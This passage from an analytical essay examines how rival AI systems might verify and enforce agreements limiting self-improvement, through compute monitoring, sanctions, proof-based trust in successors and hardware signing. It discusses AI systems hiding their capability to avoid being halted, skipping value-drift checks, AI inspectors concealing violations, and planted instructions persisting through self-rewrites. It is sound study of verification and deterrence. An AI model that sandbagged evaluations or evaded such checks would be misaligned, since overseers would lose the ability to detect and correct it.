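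The 29 days are how long it would take to break the rule, but breakout time, the time a party needs to gain a decisive lead, may be much longer. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues list two openly available models from 2025, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, that took about 4 × 10²⁴ and 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. A hidden run of 10²⁵ FLOP would use only two or three times as much, so a model trained that way with well-known methods probably wouldn't overtake the leading systems of late 2026, though it might if the party had better methods than anyone else.

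A party with a million declared chips on its own territory could also openly expel the inspectors and reach 10²⁷ FLOP in the same 29 days. Two of the proposals try to prevent this by also capping processing speed, at 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰ FLOP per second, equivalent to 10,000 and 100,000 of these chips at full speed. A single site would need about eight years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP at the lower cap and about nine and a half months at the higher one, though a party could combine several sites.

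Scher, Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge that keeping existing chips may make breakout too quick. Destroying the chips and closing the factories might make breakout take a decade or more, but the world could no longer use existing AI. They prefer to keep the chips and rely on monitoring, backed by a willingness to act. Monitoring would then give the other parties a few weeks' warning at best, so they would need to decide in advance how to respond.

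### What changes when the parties are AI systems

AI inspectors could do much of this faster than people, checking millions of records a day and comparing chip sales, electricity bills and satellite images for a whole country. They could also be easier to admit to a secret site if, as Schlegel and Sun proposed, they kept no memory of what they saw. Lawfare describes an early demonstration of privacy-preserving verification by the non-profit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic, which used code that all sides could inspect.

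But much of the system is physical. A power meter is useful only if it is attached to the right cable, and Cankaya's design requires continuous monitoring of who enters a building, what they touch and how the taps are wired. An AI party would need people or robots that it trusted inside its rival's data centres. Those data centres are also in countries whose governments can turn inspectors away. While that remains true, two AI systems can't set up this kind of monitoring without the consent of those governments and the buildings' owners.

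The parties would also be harder to inspect than human organisations in one respect. A secret human project needs many researchers, any of whom might reveal it, whereas a system that does its own research needs only a few people to look after the machines, and its copies have little reason to report it if they share its goals. Scher and Thiergart suggest training AI systems to refuse to violate international agreements, which would make each copy more like an employee who is reluctant to take part. They think this could probably be done for current systems with a few years' work, but it may be extremely difficult for much more capable ones.

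Cankaya's design also doesn't cover undeclared data centres. In the discussion *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a commenter objects that the two sides would at least need chip tracking that both trusted. Cankaya agrees that this is a very important problem, but thinks the solutions are more political than technical. An AI system might be better than a company at getting hold of undeclared computers.

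A more basic problem is that metering compute can't show whether an improvement passed the agreed check for value drift. An improvement that passed the check and one that skipped it may each take 10²³ FLOP. Baker and colleagues point out more generally that verifying a limit on FLOP doesn't show that the limit achieves its purpose. Cankaya goes further and expects compute totals to provide little information about compliance with most rules worth having.

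The changes most relevant to drift may need the least hardware. In the experiment by Højmark and colleagues, reinforcement learning shifted a model's motives, and this happens after the large pretraining run. The MIRI draft accordingly sets a separate, lower limit of 10²³ FLOP for training applied to an existing model. At the speed assumed here, 100 chips, which fit in a shipping container, would reach that limit in 29 days.

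Monitoring compute is more useful for supporting a rule on improvement methods than for replacing it. The sealed facility that repeats sampled work could also run the agreed check for value drift on sampled updates. Accounting for the declared chips' computing time would show that the operator hadn't left out any updates, except any that fit within the chip-hours inspectors couldn't explain. A party could still make whatever improvements a few hundred undeclared chips allow at a site too small to find.

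## Hidden improvement and the penalties that could deter it

Monitoring compute catches the breaches that need a lot of it. At least four kinds need little or nothing beyond what a party has already declared:

1. Better algorithms. A party keeps to its compute budget but uses forbidden methods to get more capability out of it.
2. Small-scale research. A few people, or a few copies of a system, develop new methods on too little hardware for anyone to notice, and save them for later.
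3. Unmeasured stages of development. Kaplan expects a limit on pretraining to push developers towards reinforcement learning. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, points out that a model can also gain ability by running for longer on each problem, with no further training.
4. Skipped checks. A party makes an update of a permitted size but doesn't test it for value drift, or adopts it even though it failed.

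Better algorithms and hidden research eventually produce a more capable system, which a rival may notice, though perhaps too late. But a rival may never detect a skipped check, because the system can look exactly as capable as one that was checked. If the system's values did drift, it may have no incentive to report it. Skipping the check is also the easiest breach, because it saves the party the work of checking.

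### How a fixed cap loosens

Better algorithms weaken a compute limit even when nobody breaks it. Suppose an agreement caps training runs at 10²⁴ FLOP, and the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. After t years, a run at the cap achieves what would have taken 3ᵗ × 10²⁴ FLOP at the start. That is 10²⁵ FLOP after about 2.1 years and 10²⁶ FLOP after about 4.2 years.

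Algorithmic progress also makes unmonitored hardware more capable. The MIRI draft allows up to 16 H100 chips outside monitored buildings, and at the speed assumed earlier they would take five years to do 10²⁴ FLOP. After 4.2 years of threefold annual progress, a capability that once needed 10²⁴ FLOP would need only 10²², which those chips could do in 18 days.

Threefold is near the low end of recent estimates. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives the newest estimate, which mainly concerns the compute needed to run a model, not to train it. Prices of openly available models suggest that the compute needed for a fixed score on graduate-level science questions fell about 3.2-fold a year. Pooling this with three training-based estimates gives 2.5-fold a year.

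Broader estimates of gains in training efficiency are higher. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold a year, counting all stages of training. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) also finds a median of about tenfold, using a method it describes as quite unreliable. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the model that has reached each level of capability with the least training compute so far.

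| Source | Yearly fall in compute needed | Time until a fixed cap allows ten times as much |
|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli | 2.5-fold (range 1.5 to 7.5) | 2.5 years (5.5 years to 14 months) |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 10-fold (range 2 to 400) | 1 year (3.3 years to 5 months) |
| Epoch AI | 10-fold (80% interval 2 to 50) | 1 year (3.3 years to 7 months) |
| MIRI | 60-fold | 7 months |

These figures describe a period when compute was growing quickly, and progress might slow under a cap. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that most of the measured gains between 2017 and 2023 could come from two changes: the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and a better balance between a model's size and its training data. Both help more at larger scales. In one comparison that Epoch AI describes, a modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient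 as an older design at 10¹⁵ FLOP, and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. If so, part of the apparent progress in algorithms came from larger training runs, which a cap would stop.

The evidence for this is thin, because the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP and the paper extrapolates from there to 10²³. Epoch AI also credits much of the progress to better training data, which doesn't require larger runs. DistilBERT, an early language model, learned from a larger model's output and kept 97% of that model's abilities with 3% of the compute. A cap on compute would still become less restrictive over time, though probably more slowly than the highest estimates imply.

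The obvious remedy is to lower the cap, and *Article IV* of the draft treaty on the website If Anyone Builds It lets a technical secretariat do so. But a lower cap is harder to police. If the cap fell to 10²³ FLOP to offset a tenfold gain, inspectors who need 30 days to find a hidden site would have to find sites of just under 100 chips, instead of just under 1,000. Barnett expects the whole approach to become infeasible eventually, for instance if a single consumer chip could train a dangerous model.

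### Progress on a fixed stock of chips

A party at its cap could still use its permitted chips to run AI researchers, whose discoveries would let the same chips do more research. Tadepalli's estimate addresses whether this process can accelerate without new hardware. In the model, acceleration requires fast enough improvement in both efficiency, meaning how much research each unit of compute produces on tasks that AI can already do, and the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency gains alone are not enough because the tasks that only humans can do would limit progress, and a growing share alone is not enough because a fixed number of AI researchers would have to cover more and more tasks.

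Each condition compares a rate of progress with the growth in research effort that produced it. Efficiency grew by 0.92 log units a year, and research effort at the leading laboratories grew by 0.86. The ratio is 1.07, so each doubling of cumulative effort made AI about 2.1 times as efficient, and anything above 2 is enough to sustain the next doubling. The corresponding ratio for the share of tasks is 3.45, well above the threshold of 1.

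Efficiency is therefore the likely bottleneck, and we can't tell from the data whether it is above or below the threshold. Both conditions held in 49% of 200,000 simulations that varied the inputs. Tadepalli warns that this figure is not the probability of an explosion. The model also leaves out the compute needed for training and experiments, which a cap would restrict most.

That omission matters for small hidden projects. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a review by a University of Chicago team, which found that the largest past algorithmic advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* explains why with a hypothetical example. A new method might be twice as efficient as the old one at 10¹⁵ FLOP and a thousand times as efficient at 10²⁵, so researchers would have to test it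 at many scales to learn its value. A hidden group with a hundred chips could collect promising ideas but couldn't tell which would work in a frontier system. It could still try them all as soon as the agreement collapsed.

### Restricting the research itself

A cap would last longer if nobody improved the algorithms, so the draft treaty restricts research as well as compute. *Article VIII* covers four areas:

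- better methods for creating frontier models, if they make the models more capable or make AI more efficient to develop or use;
- training methods that spread the work over many sites or suit consumer hardware;
- approaches to AI other than machine learning;
- advances in making AI chips.

*Article IX* would have each country enforce the restrictions through an agency that tells researchers what is off limits, gives them a secure way to report a forbidden discovery made by accident, and penalises those who do forbidden research anyway. An international body could interview people who used to work in restricted areas, track their jobs and whereabouts, and place auditors in high-risk organisations. The notes to the article quote the head of Amazon's AGI laboratory, who would trust fewer than 150 people with a huge amount of compute to develop a frontier model. Scher and colleagues count thousands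 or tens of thousands of people with relevant skills, but a secret project might need some of this smaller group.

Barnett thinks governments would need some restrictions of this kind to hold AI back for more than a few months. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 mechanisms for checking compliance but makes no recommendation about which research to forbid.

Drawing that boundary is one of the main difficulties. Scher and colleagues want the restrictions to be as narrow as possible so people can still build specialised AI, but a method that makes a medical model cheaper to train may do the same for a general one. A literal reading of the ban on making AI more efficient to use would cover much ordinary engineering. The inspectors would also be following people who have broken no law, and some of them might move to countries that refuse to cooperate. An honest state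 could have trouble too, because it can't prove that it has no secret laboratory without opening its classified sites.

A more serious objection is that AI systems may start doing the research themselves. Barnett concedes that restrictions on humans would then be far less effective. A model that takes 10,000 or more chips to train may run on a handful, so an inspector would have to monitor what existing models are doing as well as the training of new ones.

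A research ban would also rule out more than the promise does. The promise allows careful improvement, and a system can't find out whether a change is safe without studying it. Rivals that want to keep improving would need a narrower rule, perhaps one that lets them study new methods but adopt only those that have passed the check. Each would then build up a stock of untried methods, and the other would have to trust it not to use them.

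### How likely detection has to be

Since some breaches will escape notice, the parties need to know how much detection is enough. The numerical game gives an answer for its own payoffs, with q, the chance that fast methods preserve a system's values, at 0.8. Suppose that detecting a breach has only one consequence: the victim stops holding back and both sides race. Let d be the chance of detecting the breach in time, before it has brought any advantage. A cheat gets 0.74 if it escapes and 0.48 if it doesn't, while an honest party gets 0.60. Cheating doesn't pay if

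0.74 × (1 − d) + 0.48 × d ≤ 0.60

which means that d has to be at least 0.14/0.26, or about 0.54.

False alarms raise the chance of detection needed to deter hidden improvement, because they make honesty less rewarding. If an honest party has a 10% chance of setting off a false alarm that restarts the race, its expected payoff is 0.9 × 0.60 + 0.1 × 0.48, or 0.588. The chance of detection then has to be at least 0.152/0.26, or about 0.58. Each further percentage point of false alarms raises the required chance of detection by a little under half a point, so a more sensitive detector improves deterrence only if it gains at least that much detection for each extra point of false alarms.

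A slow search can still deter cheating if a breach takes long enough to produce an advantage. With a 10% chance of discovery each month, the cumulative chance passes 54% in the eighth month. The deterrent would fail if a cheater could gain a decisive lead in six months, and better algorithms shorten the time needed to gain one.

The same arithmetic applies to skipped checks. Suppose inspectors rerun the check on a random 5% of updates and always recognise an update that should have failed. A party that adopts 15 failing updates has just under a 54% chance of getting caught, and the chance passes the threshold only with the sixteenth. By then, the party's values might have changed a lot. Inspectors could rerun more checks, but each rerun takes compute and exposes more of the party's work.

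Deterrence depends on a potential cheat's estimate of d, not its true value. A system that understands its rival's inspectors better than they understand themselves may know of a gap in their inspections that makes its risk of being caught almost zero. If parties overestimate the inspectors, the inspectors can deter cheating that they could not detect, but only until someone tests them.

### What sanctions and repetition add

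So far, the only punishment in the calculation is a return to the race. The natural remedy for a breach would be to make the cheater delete its improved system, but Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. Ordinary training leaves many copies of a model on different machines, and the largest open models take up only about a terabyte, so the victim could never be sure that every copy was gone.

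A sanction would therefore have to take away something else, such as money or access to chips. The table shows how a penalty, in the same units as the game's payoffs, changes the result. The last two columns assume that an honest party is penalized 10% of the time because of a false alarm.

| Penalty | Detection needed, no false alarms | Detection needed, 10% false alarms | Honest party's payoff, 10% false alarms |
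|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 54% | 58% | 0.588 |
| 0.2 | 30% | 37% | 0.568 |
| 0.5 | 18% | 27% | 0.538 |
| 1 | 11% | 20% | 0.488 |

A large penalty can make up for poor detection, but only within limits, because false alarms penalize honest parties too. With 10% false alarms, a penalty above 1.08 would leave an honest party with less than the 0.48 it gets in a race, so it would do better not to sign.

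Repeated interaction can sustain restraint when every breach is visible, and it also helps when some go unnoticed. Suppose there is always a 90% chance of another round, and both sides race permanently once a breach is detected, even if it is detected only after the round ends. A 13% chance of detection per round is then enough to deter a party from cheating continually. If the chance of another round is 95%, a 6% chance of detection is enough.

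Both effects disappear if one breach wins permanently. An undetected cheat then gets 0.74 in every later round, and an honest party gets 0.60, so the outcome depends entirely on the first round. Deterrence again requires at least a 54% chance of detection in that round, however many rounds remain. Fines don't help either, because nobody can collect them from a party that has already won. A sanction can deter such a breach only if it takes effect before the lead becomes decisive.

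States would also have to be willing to impose the penalty. Barnett notes that enforcement might in extreme cases require military force, and that leaders may be reluctant to commit to this. But leaders alarmed enough to restrain their own AI would probably be alarmed enough to act against someone else's. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the draft agreement requires members only to "assist, or not impede, reasonable measures" to enforce the ban on countries that haven't signed.

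Inspectors that are themselves AI systems can add to the problem. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) models a population in which AI variants spread in proportion to the resources they keep. Aligned variants leave a share for humans, while misaligned ones keep everything. The misaligned variants spread unless their expected penalty (the chance of detection times the fraction of resources they lose if caught) is at least as large as that share.

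If the monitors come from the same population, detection gets worse as misaligned variants become more common. Suppose aligned variants give up 20% of their resources, and honest monitors catch half of the misaligned ones and take 80% of what they have. The expected penalty starts at 40%, so a few misaligned variants die out. Once they make up half of the population, the penalty has fallen to 20%, the same as what aligned variants give up, and above that share the misaligned variants take over. An agreement could fail in the same way if its parties lend their own AIs as inspectors, seeming stable until too many of the inspectors are hiding violations of their own.

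### Voluntary commitments with sanctions

In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) ask whether competitors would choose to expose themselves to sanctions. In their model, pairs of teams race through about 100 rounds of development for a large prize. Safe development costs more. Unsafe development is one and a half times as fast in the main example, but it may cause a disaster that wipes out the team's gains. Teams tend to copy strategies that have done well.

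Without sanctions, teams learn to be safe when the risk of disaster is above 78%. Below 33%, the risk is worth taking for everyone. Between those levels, teams learn to be unsafe even though they would be better off if all were safe.

Han and colleagues then let the two teams commit to safety before they start. The commitment holds only if both agree. If a team breaks it, its partner or an outside institution can slow that team down. A team that never committed faces no sanction.

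This arrangement greatly reduces unsafe development in the middle range. The successful strategy is to commit, stay safe if the partner also commits, punish a partner that cheats, and develop unsafely against anyone who refuses to commit. Teams that refuse therefore gain no advantage over those that have committed. When the risk is low, most teams decline to commit and take the risk openly, which is better for everyone. Punishing all unsafe development, including by teams that never promised to be safe, suppresses this useful risk-taking.

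The sanction has to do serious harm to the cheat but little to the punisher. When punishing slows both of them equally, some teams make the promise and then break it. This is a problem for rivals in a close race, since a sanction such as a trade embargo may harm the party imposing it nearly as much as the cheat.

The result supports a conditional promise backed by penalties, but such a promise is easier to sustain in the model than it would be in a self-improvement race. In the model, teams can see a breach from the previous round and respond to it, and the race is long enough for a punished cheat to fall behind. A disaster also harms only the team that took the risk, whereas in a real race, an AI that wins after its values have drifted may leave everyone with nothing.

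### When a capable system hides its capability

An agreement that stops any system above a certain level gives a system near that level a reason to seem weaker than it is. Mohseni works out when this happens between an AI and the humans overseeing it. Three conditions matter:

1. The humans would halt a highly capable AI if they recognised it as one.
2. Such AIs are rare enough that the humans let an AI continue when they can't tell.
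3. Hiding costs the AI less than it expects to gain by continuing, allowing for the chance that the evaluation exposes the concealment.

Under these conditions, in every equilibrium that Mohseni considers, all highly capable AIs hide their capability, including aligned ones, as long as they value continuing to operate. Humans then can't use an evaluation to distinguish strong systems from weak ones, because both produce the same results. Catching an AI hiding its capability also doesn't show that its goals are bad.

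For example, if continuing is worth 1 to the AI and an evaluation exposes concealment 30% of the time, the AI will hide whenever the drawbacks of hiding amount to less than 0.7. If evaluations exposed it 95% of the time, drawbacks of just over 0.05 would be enough to stop it. Researchers have already got language models to underperform deliberately on tests of their abilities, though this doesn't establish whether present systems do so unprompted.

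The same logic would apply between two rivals that agreed to stop at a certain level, including limits based on measures such as perplexity. Concealment also lowers d, because a party that has secretly improved can still pass a test of its level. Mohseni recommends that the decision to halt should not depend on capability alone, since such a rule gives every capable system a reason to hide its capability. Rivals could also reduce what a party loses by being honest. A party that declared it had reached the limit might keep the right to use its system for approved work, while one that hid the fact would lose that right.

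### Why a dominant party struggles to promise restraint

Penalties work only if somebody can impose them. If one party gains a decisive lead, whether by cheating or by careful methods that worked better, it will keep its promises only if it wants to. The weaker side can foresee this. In another of Mohseni's results, humans can halt the development of a more powerful AI after a first period of cooperation, and they do so whenever they expect worse terms later, even if continuing could leave both sides better off. A binding promise about the later terms would prevent this loss, but it has to be made while the weaker side still has some leverage.

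Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, examine how a state might make such a promise. They imagine that the United States is about to acquire AI powerful enough to threaten its adversaries' survival, and that those adversaries might attack first to prevent this. To reassure them, the United States would have to show that it wouldn't use its advantage in that way.

It faces two problems. The first, which Patell and Guest call the power shift problem, is that consequences that matter to a country today may be trivial to it once it dominates. A damaged reputation, for instance, matters less to a state that no longer needs anyone's cooperation. The second, the type shift problem, is that the country's intentions may change, because new leaders take over or because power changes the old ones. This second problem is especially acute for a self-improving AI, because its values may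 drift.

Spending money to prove good intentions doesn't work well either. In most disputes, a costly gesture is informative because only a sincere party would pay for it. Here, an aggressive state gains even more than a peaceful one from calming its adversaries, because it gets a chance to dominate them later. It would therefore be willing to spend the same amount, wait, and then break its word.

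A deposit that the state forfeits if it breaks its promise is more likely to work, because it changes what the state stands to gain by breaking it. Patell and Guest suggest placing AI chips in a country that the United States doesn't control. Americans could use the chips remotely, but the host could seize or destroy them after a breach. The deposit would have to be very large. If breaking the promise is worth 0.4 and the host has an even chance of acting before the dominant state recovers its chips by force, the deposit must be worth at least 0.8. Powerful AI could also make chips so abundant that losing the deposit would hardly matter.

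The strongest assurance would be to make the threatening action impossible, for instance by building AI systems that lack certain abilities or refuse certain orders. But nobody can yet make an AI refuse reliably, and an adversary would also need proof that there were no other systems without these limits.

Patell and Guest are more optimistic when the adversary doubts that total dominance is possible, that the United States will achieve it, or that it would last. Several weak measures together might then be enough to make an attack look like the worse gamble. For AI rivals, this is another reason to agree early, while neither expects to win outright.

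### Threats and extortion

A device that lets an AI system commit to restraint could also let it commit to carrying out threats. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists threats and extortion among the risks that arise when AI systems can make commitments, along with commitments that are too rigid or mistaken.

The numerical game shows how extortion could work. Suppose system A demands to go fast in 30% of rounds while B is always careful, and threatens to race permanently if B refuses. The deal would give A about 0.64 and B about 0.49. If A can't bind itself, B can ignore the demand, because carrying out the threat would give A only 0.48, compared with 0.60 under equal restraint. If A can bind itself, B gets 0.49 by giving in and 0.48 by refusing, so it does slightly better by giving in. If both systems bind themselves to such demands at once, neither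 can back down, and they race.

B can protect itself by committing to a program that is careful only towards a rival that is always careful. A then gains nothing from its demand and does better to drop it. This works only if A reads B's program before making the threat. If A commits first, B's best reply is to yield, so each system has a reason to commit before the other does. That hurry makes mistaken commitments more likely, and they may be just as hard to undo as good ones.

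Hammond and colleagues suggest several research directions, including limits on AI systems' ability to make commitments, human involvement in decisions, institutions, and greater transparency between systems. Limits on commitment would have to be selective, since an agreement to limit self-improvement requires some ability to commit. A gatekeeper that can only block a system's own updates is fairly safe, because the only threat it gives its owner is to remove it. Requiring a person to approve any punishment would weaken extortion, because the person might refuse, but it would also weaken the deterrent against real breaches.

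An institution could control the penalties and apply them only after finding a breach, so that neither party could use them as a bargaining tool. Patell and Guest discuss a military version, a weapon called an "active shield" that can fire only in response to aggression. An automatic penalty like this, which nobody could call off, would require a reliable way to recognise a breach. With a 10% false-alarm rate, it would punish an honest party one time in ten.

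## Binding later versions of each system

An agreement that allows careful self-improvement is unusual because it lets the signatory replace itself. After fifty permitted improvements, the agreement would have to bind a system that never signed it and may be far more capable than the one that did. A state that signs a missile treaty, by contrast, remains in place. Its governments change, but the same courts, archives and ministries carry the obligation from one to the next.

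The promise can fail at any of these replacements. A successor's goals may have drifted away from what the agreement protects. Even if its goals are intact, its new design may let it bypass the gatekeeper, the short program that decides which updates it may adopt. The system might also build a separate agent and treat it as outside the agreement.

An instruction can persist through many rewrites of an AI system. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of Hyperagents, a system in which one AI agent rewrites both a second agent and its own method of rewriting. Researchers planted tasks that led the first agent to add a standing instruction to skip a basic web security check. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on ordinary tasks, even after further rounds of improvement on clean tasks. But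 Hyperagents wasn't in a race, where a successor would gain by dropping its predecessor's promise.

### Why a system can't prove that its successor reasons soundly

The best assurance would be a proof that every successor keeps the promise. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) studied systems that approve building very similar systems with similar goals, which approve others in turn. They called these agents "tiling" because the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor.

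Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, work through the problem with a cautious two-part system. The first part suggests an action and supplies a proof that the action is at least as good as a safe default, such as doing nothing. The second part checks the proof. The system takes the action if the proof is valid and follows the default otherwise. The same rule applies when the suggested action is to replace the system itself.

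Suppose this system wants to adopt a faster version with the same structure. It can't work out everything the new version will do, so it needs a general argument:

1. The successor does only what it can prove to be safe, or follows the default.
2. Whatever the successor proves is true.
3. Therefore the successor will act safely.

The system can establish the first step by reading the successor's code. The second step fails if both versions use the same rules of proof, because the system would have to use those rules to prove that they are consistent, which Gödel's theorem shows is impossible. By Löb's theorem, which also explains why two FairBots cooperate, a system that accepted the second step for every statement could prove anything, including that the successor's default is the worst possible policy. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call this the Löbian obstacle. The first version therefore can't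 use the three-step argument to trust the second, even though the designers used it to trust the first.

A system can prove that its successor's rules are sound if its own rules are stronger. Let T₀ be ordinary set theory. T₁ is T₀ with added axioms stating that whatever T₀ proves is true, and T₂ adds the same axioms about T₁. Three generations then look like this:

| Version | Rules of proof | Successor it can approve |
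|---|---|---|
| First | T₂ | One that uses T₁ |
| Second | T₁ | One that uses T₀ |
| Third | T₀ | None, by this argument |

The third version may think a thousand times faster than the first, but it can't prove some things the first could, so its improvement stops there. Fallenstein and Soares point out that a system starting from T₇ could rewrite itself only seven times. Each rival would also know when the other was about to run out of provable improvements and be tempted to switch to fast, unproven ones.

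### What the partial solutions give up

Letting a system simply trust its successors creates a different problem, which Fallenstein and Soares call the procrastination paradox. A system has the goal of getting a button pressed, with no deadline. It reasons that if it waits, its next version will either press the button or have good reason to believe that a later version will. So it waits, every later version reasons the same way, and the button never gets pressed. A system that had promised to dismantle a hidden laboratory, with no deadline, could also put it off forever.

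A more promising solution uses an endless series of proof systems, each of which can prove the next one sound for a limited class of statements. These statements must have the form "for every time t, condition C holds up to t", where a computer can check C for any given t. An AI system using this series can justify an unlimited number of rewrites, but it can't extend the guarantee of soundness to claims that something will eventually happen.

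This limit matters less for a promise of restraint than for many other goals. "Up to time t, the system has adopted no unchecked change" has the right form if a computer can check the record. "The system will eventually report every breach" doesn't, but a 30-day deadline would fix that. Drafters would therefore have a reason to write an agreement as prohibitions and deadlines.

Other solutions give up something else:

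- A suitable environment. Soares (2014), in *Tiling agents in causal graphs*, shows that proof-based agents can approve successors like themselves in a world with a particular structure of causes and effects. The real world may not have that structure, or the agent may be unable to prove that it does.
- Freedom to rewrite everything. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests letting the second agent think but not act, which for a self-modifying machine could mean fixing parts of its code. The gatekeeper is a fixed part of this kind, but it would have to judge proposals from ever more capable systems without getting any better itself.
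- Ordinary assumptions about knowledge. Löb's theorem relies on three of them: that a reasoner knows what follows from what it knows, that it knows that it knows it, and that it knows every theorem of its logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) constructs two logics that avoid the obstacle, which requires weakening at least one of the three.

An engineer might object that nobody needs to trust a successor's reasoning in general. Existing tools can prove particular facts about particular programs, and a system could choose a successor simple enough for those tools to check. Amin's *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* proposes something similar for programs that modify themselves. It requires each modification to carry a proof, so that the whole system keeps certain properties.

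This may work well for the next version. It is harder for the thousandth, because the 999th will design it on principles that the first doesn't understand. The first version therefore needs some general reason to believe that each version will choose the next one well. Here too, promising restraint requires less than preserving goals, because only the gatekeeper's control of updates has to persist.

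### When trust rests on tests

Present AI systems don't act on proofs, and their developers judge new versions mostly by testing them. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore proposes approximate trust in a successor over a limited period instead of exact verification. But Fallenstein and Soares report that a system that used probabilities instead of proofs to avoid the Löbian obstacle was still subject to the procrastination paradox, in almost the same form.

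This kind of trust also declines as changes accumulate. If each permitted change independently has a 0.99 probability of preserving the commitment, the commitment survives 50 changes with probability 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61.

| Chance that one change preserves the commitment | After 10 changes | After 50 | After 100 | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 90% | 61% | 37% | Almost 0 |
| 0.999 | 99% | 95% | 90% | 37% |
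| 0.9999 | 99.9% | 99.5% | 99% | 90% |

An agreement also needs both sides to keep it. If each system makes 50 changes and its commitment has a 99% chance of surviving each one, the chance that both commitments survive is 37%. Conditional restraint in the numerical game required just over 66% confidence in the rival. Without new evidence, confidence in a rival that was completely trustworthy at the start would fall below that level at the rival's forty-first change.

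The calculation assumes that failures are independent. If a party's method of carrying the commitment forward instead either always works or never does, and there is a 99% chance that it always works, the commitment still has a 99% chance of surviving 50 changes. Real systems probably fall between these cases.

The commitment has a lasting chance of survival only if the risk of breaking it shrinks with each change. Suppose the risk is 1% for the first change and, for each later one, 1% divided by the square of that change's number. The commitment then has about a 98% chance of surviving an unlimited number of changes. But the risk at the fiftieth change would have to be four in a million, and an inspector would need about 750,000 tests without a failure to be 95% confident that the risk was that low.

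*Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (Scrivens, 2026) shows that such strictness also means rejecting more safe changes. A test-based check scores each proposed change and accepts those that score well, but the scores of safe and unsafe changes overlap. If the two sets of scores follow bell curves whose centres are one standard deviation apart, a check that accepts 1% of unsafe changes accepts only 9% of safe ones. A check that accepts 0.1% of unsafe changes accepts under 2% of safe ones.

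If the chances of accepting an unsafe change must add up to no more than 1 over a million proposals, the best check of this kind would accept about 87 safe changes. Scrivens compares this with about 500,000 for a check that relies on proof. The gap depends heavily on how well the tests separate safe changes from unsafe ones. If the curves were four standard deviations apart, a check that let through 0.1% of unsafe changes would accept 82% of safe ones. But in three experimental systems, Scrivens measured separations of less than a tenth of a standard deviation, which makes such a check barely better than chance.

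Scrivens tested a proof-based alternative that accepts only changes small enough that they provably can't make a safe system unsafe. On GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, it accepted 35% of safe changes and no unsafe ones, but the guarantee relied on an estimate of how sensitive the model was to change. This limit would exclude major redesigns, which might improve a system the most.

Whatever check the parties use, it would help to compare each new version with the version that made the promise. *SAHOO* (2026), a proposed set of safeguards for self-improving systems, measures drift this way. If the parties compared each version only with the one before it and allowed a shift of one point on some scale each time, fifty acceptable changes could move a system fifty points.

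The second is to renew the check itself. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), a review of robots that improve themselves, cites a system whose saved checker was wrong about 91% of the later attempts it passed. The review recommends that no changeable part of a system should both propose changes and judge them. Pu and colleagues add that a party that revises its method of improvement has to reassess the safeguards that depended on the old method. For rivals, this means that part of the judging should happen outside the changing system.

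### Passing the rival's inspection first

The most direct way to bind successors is to require the rival's approval before any of them runs freely. Each party would submit every new version to a sealed facility, where the rival's inspector would apply the agreed check, and the gatekeeper would install only versions that passed. If the inspector caught nine out of ten changes that would break the commitment, the commitment's chance of surviving 50 changes would rise from 61% to 95%.

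Inspecting each new version would also be slow. In the AI Futures Project's fictional scenario, the mutual evaluation of Elara-3 and Agent-4 took a week. At that rate, each system could improve at most 52 times a year. The parties could combine many small changes into each version, but larger changes are harder to judge. They would also have to inspect each new version before it can act in the world, because restoring the old version doesn't undo what the new one has already done.

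A biased inspector might reject acceptable successors to slow the other side down, and this would be hard to detect if the facility deleted its evidence afterwards. The parties could agree that neither side's new version runs until both have passed, so that a false rejection also delays the inspector's own side. This works when the parties are equally advanced, but a party that is ahead may welcome a delay to both sides because it preserves its lead.

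Unequal ability is a more serious problem. The more capable party can understand its rival's successor, but the weaker party may miss something hidden in the stronger party's successor. The gap could then widen with every version the weaker party wrongly approves. It would do better to insist on small changes between versions and to stop approving new versions once its inspector can no longer understand them.

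Of the three methods, this one makes renegotiation easiest. Terms that suited the first versions may not suit much later ones, and the parties can revise them at each inspection. But each party can also withhold approval until the other concedes something. To prevent that, the agreement could keep the old terms in force unless both sides accept new ones, and have a neutral facility run the inspections.

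### Putting the restriction in hardware

A restriction outside the system would hold even if a successor no longer aimed to keep the promise. For example, AI chips could refuse to load any program without a valid digital signature, and each party could hold half of the signing key. Neither could then run a new version on those chips without the other's consent.

The risk of failure would come mainly from attacks on the chips, and each permitted improvement could make the system better at attacking them. So the risk could grow with each version, when it needs to shrink. The parties would have to replace the hardware as they improved, which is slow. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, manufacturing enough "treaty-compliant" chips takes nearly a year. For the first few months, the parties shut down about 90% of the world's AI computing power, cut the fast connections between the remaining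 chips, and hope that hidden chips make up less than 5% of the total. Even if they are right, a cheat could have about half as much computing power as everyone still running legally. Once auditors have devices to check what the servers are doing, the parties can restore the connections and gradually bring the data centres back online.

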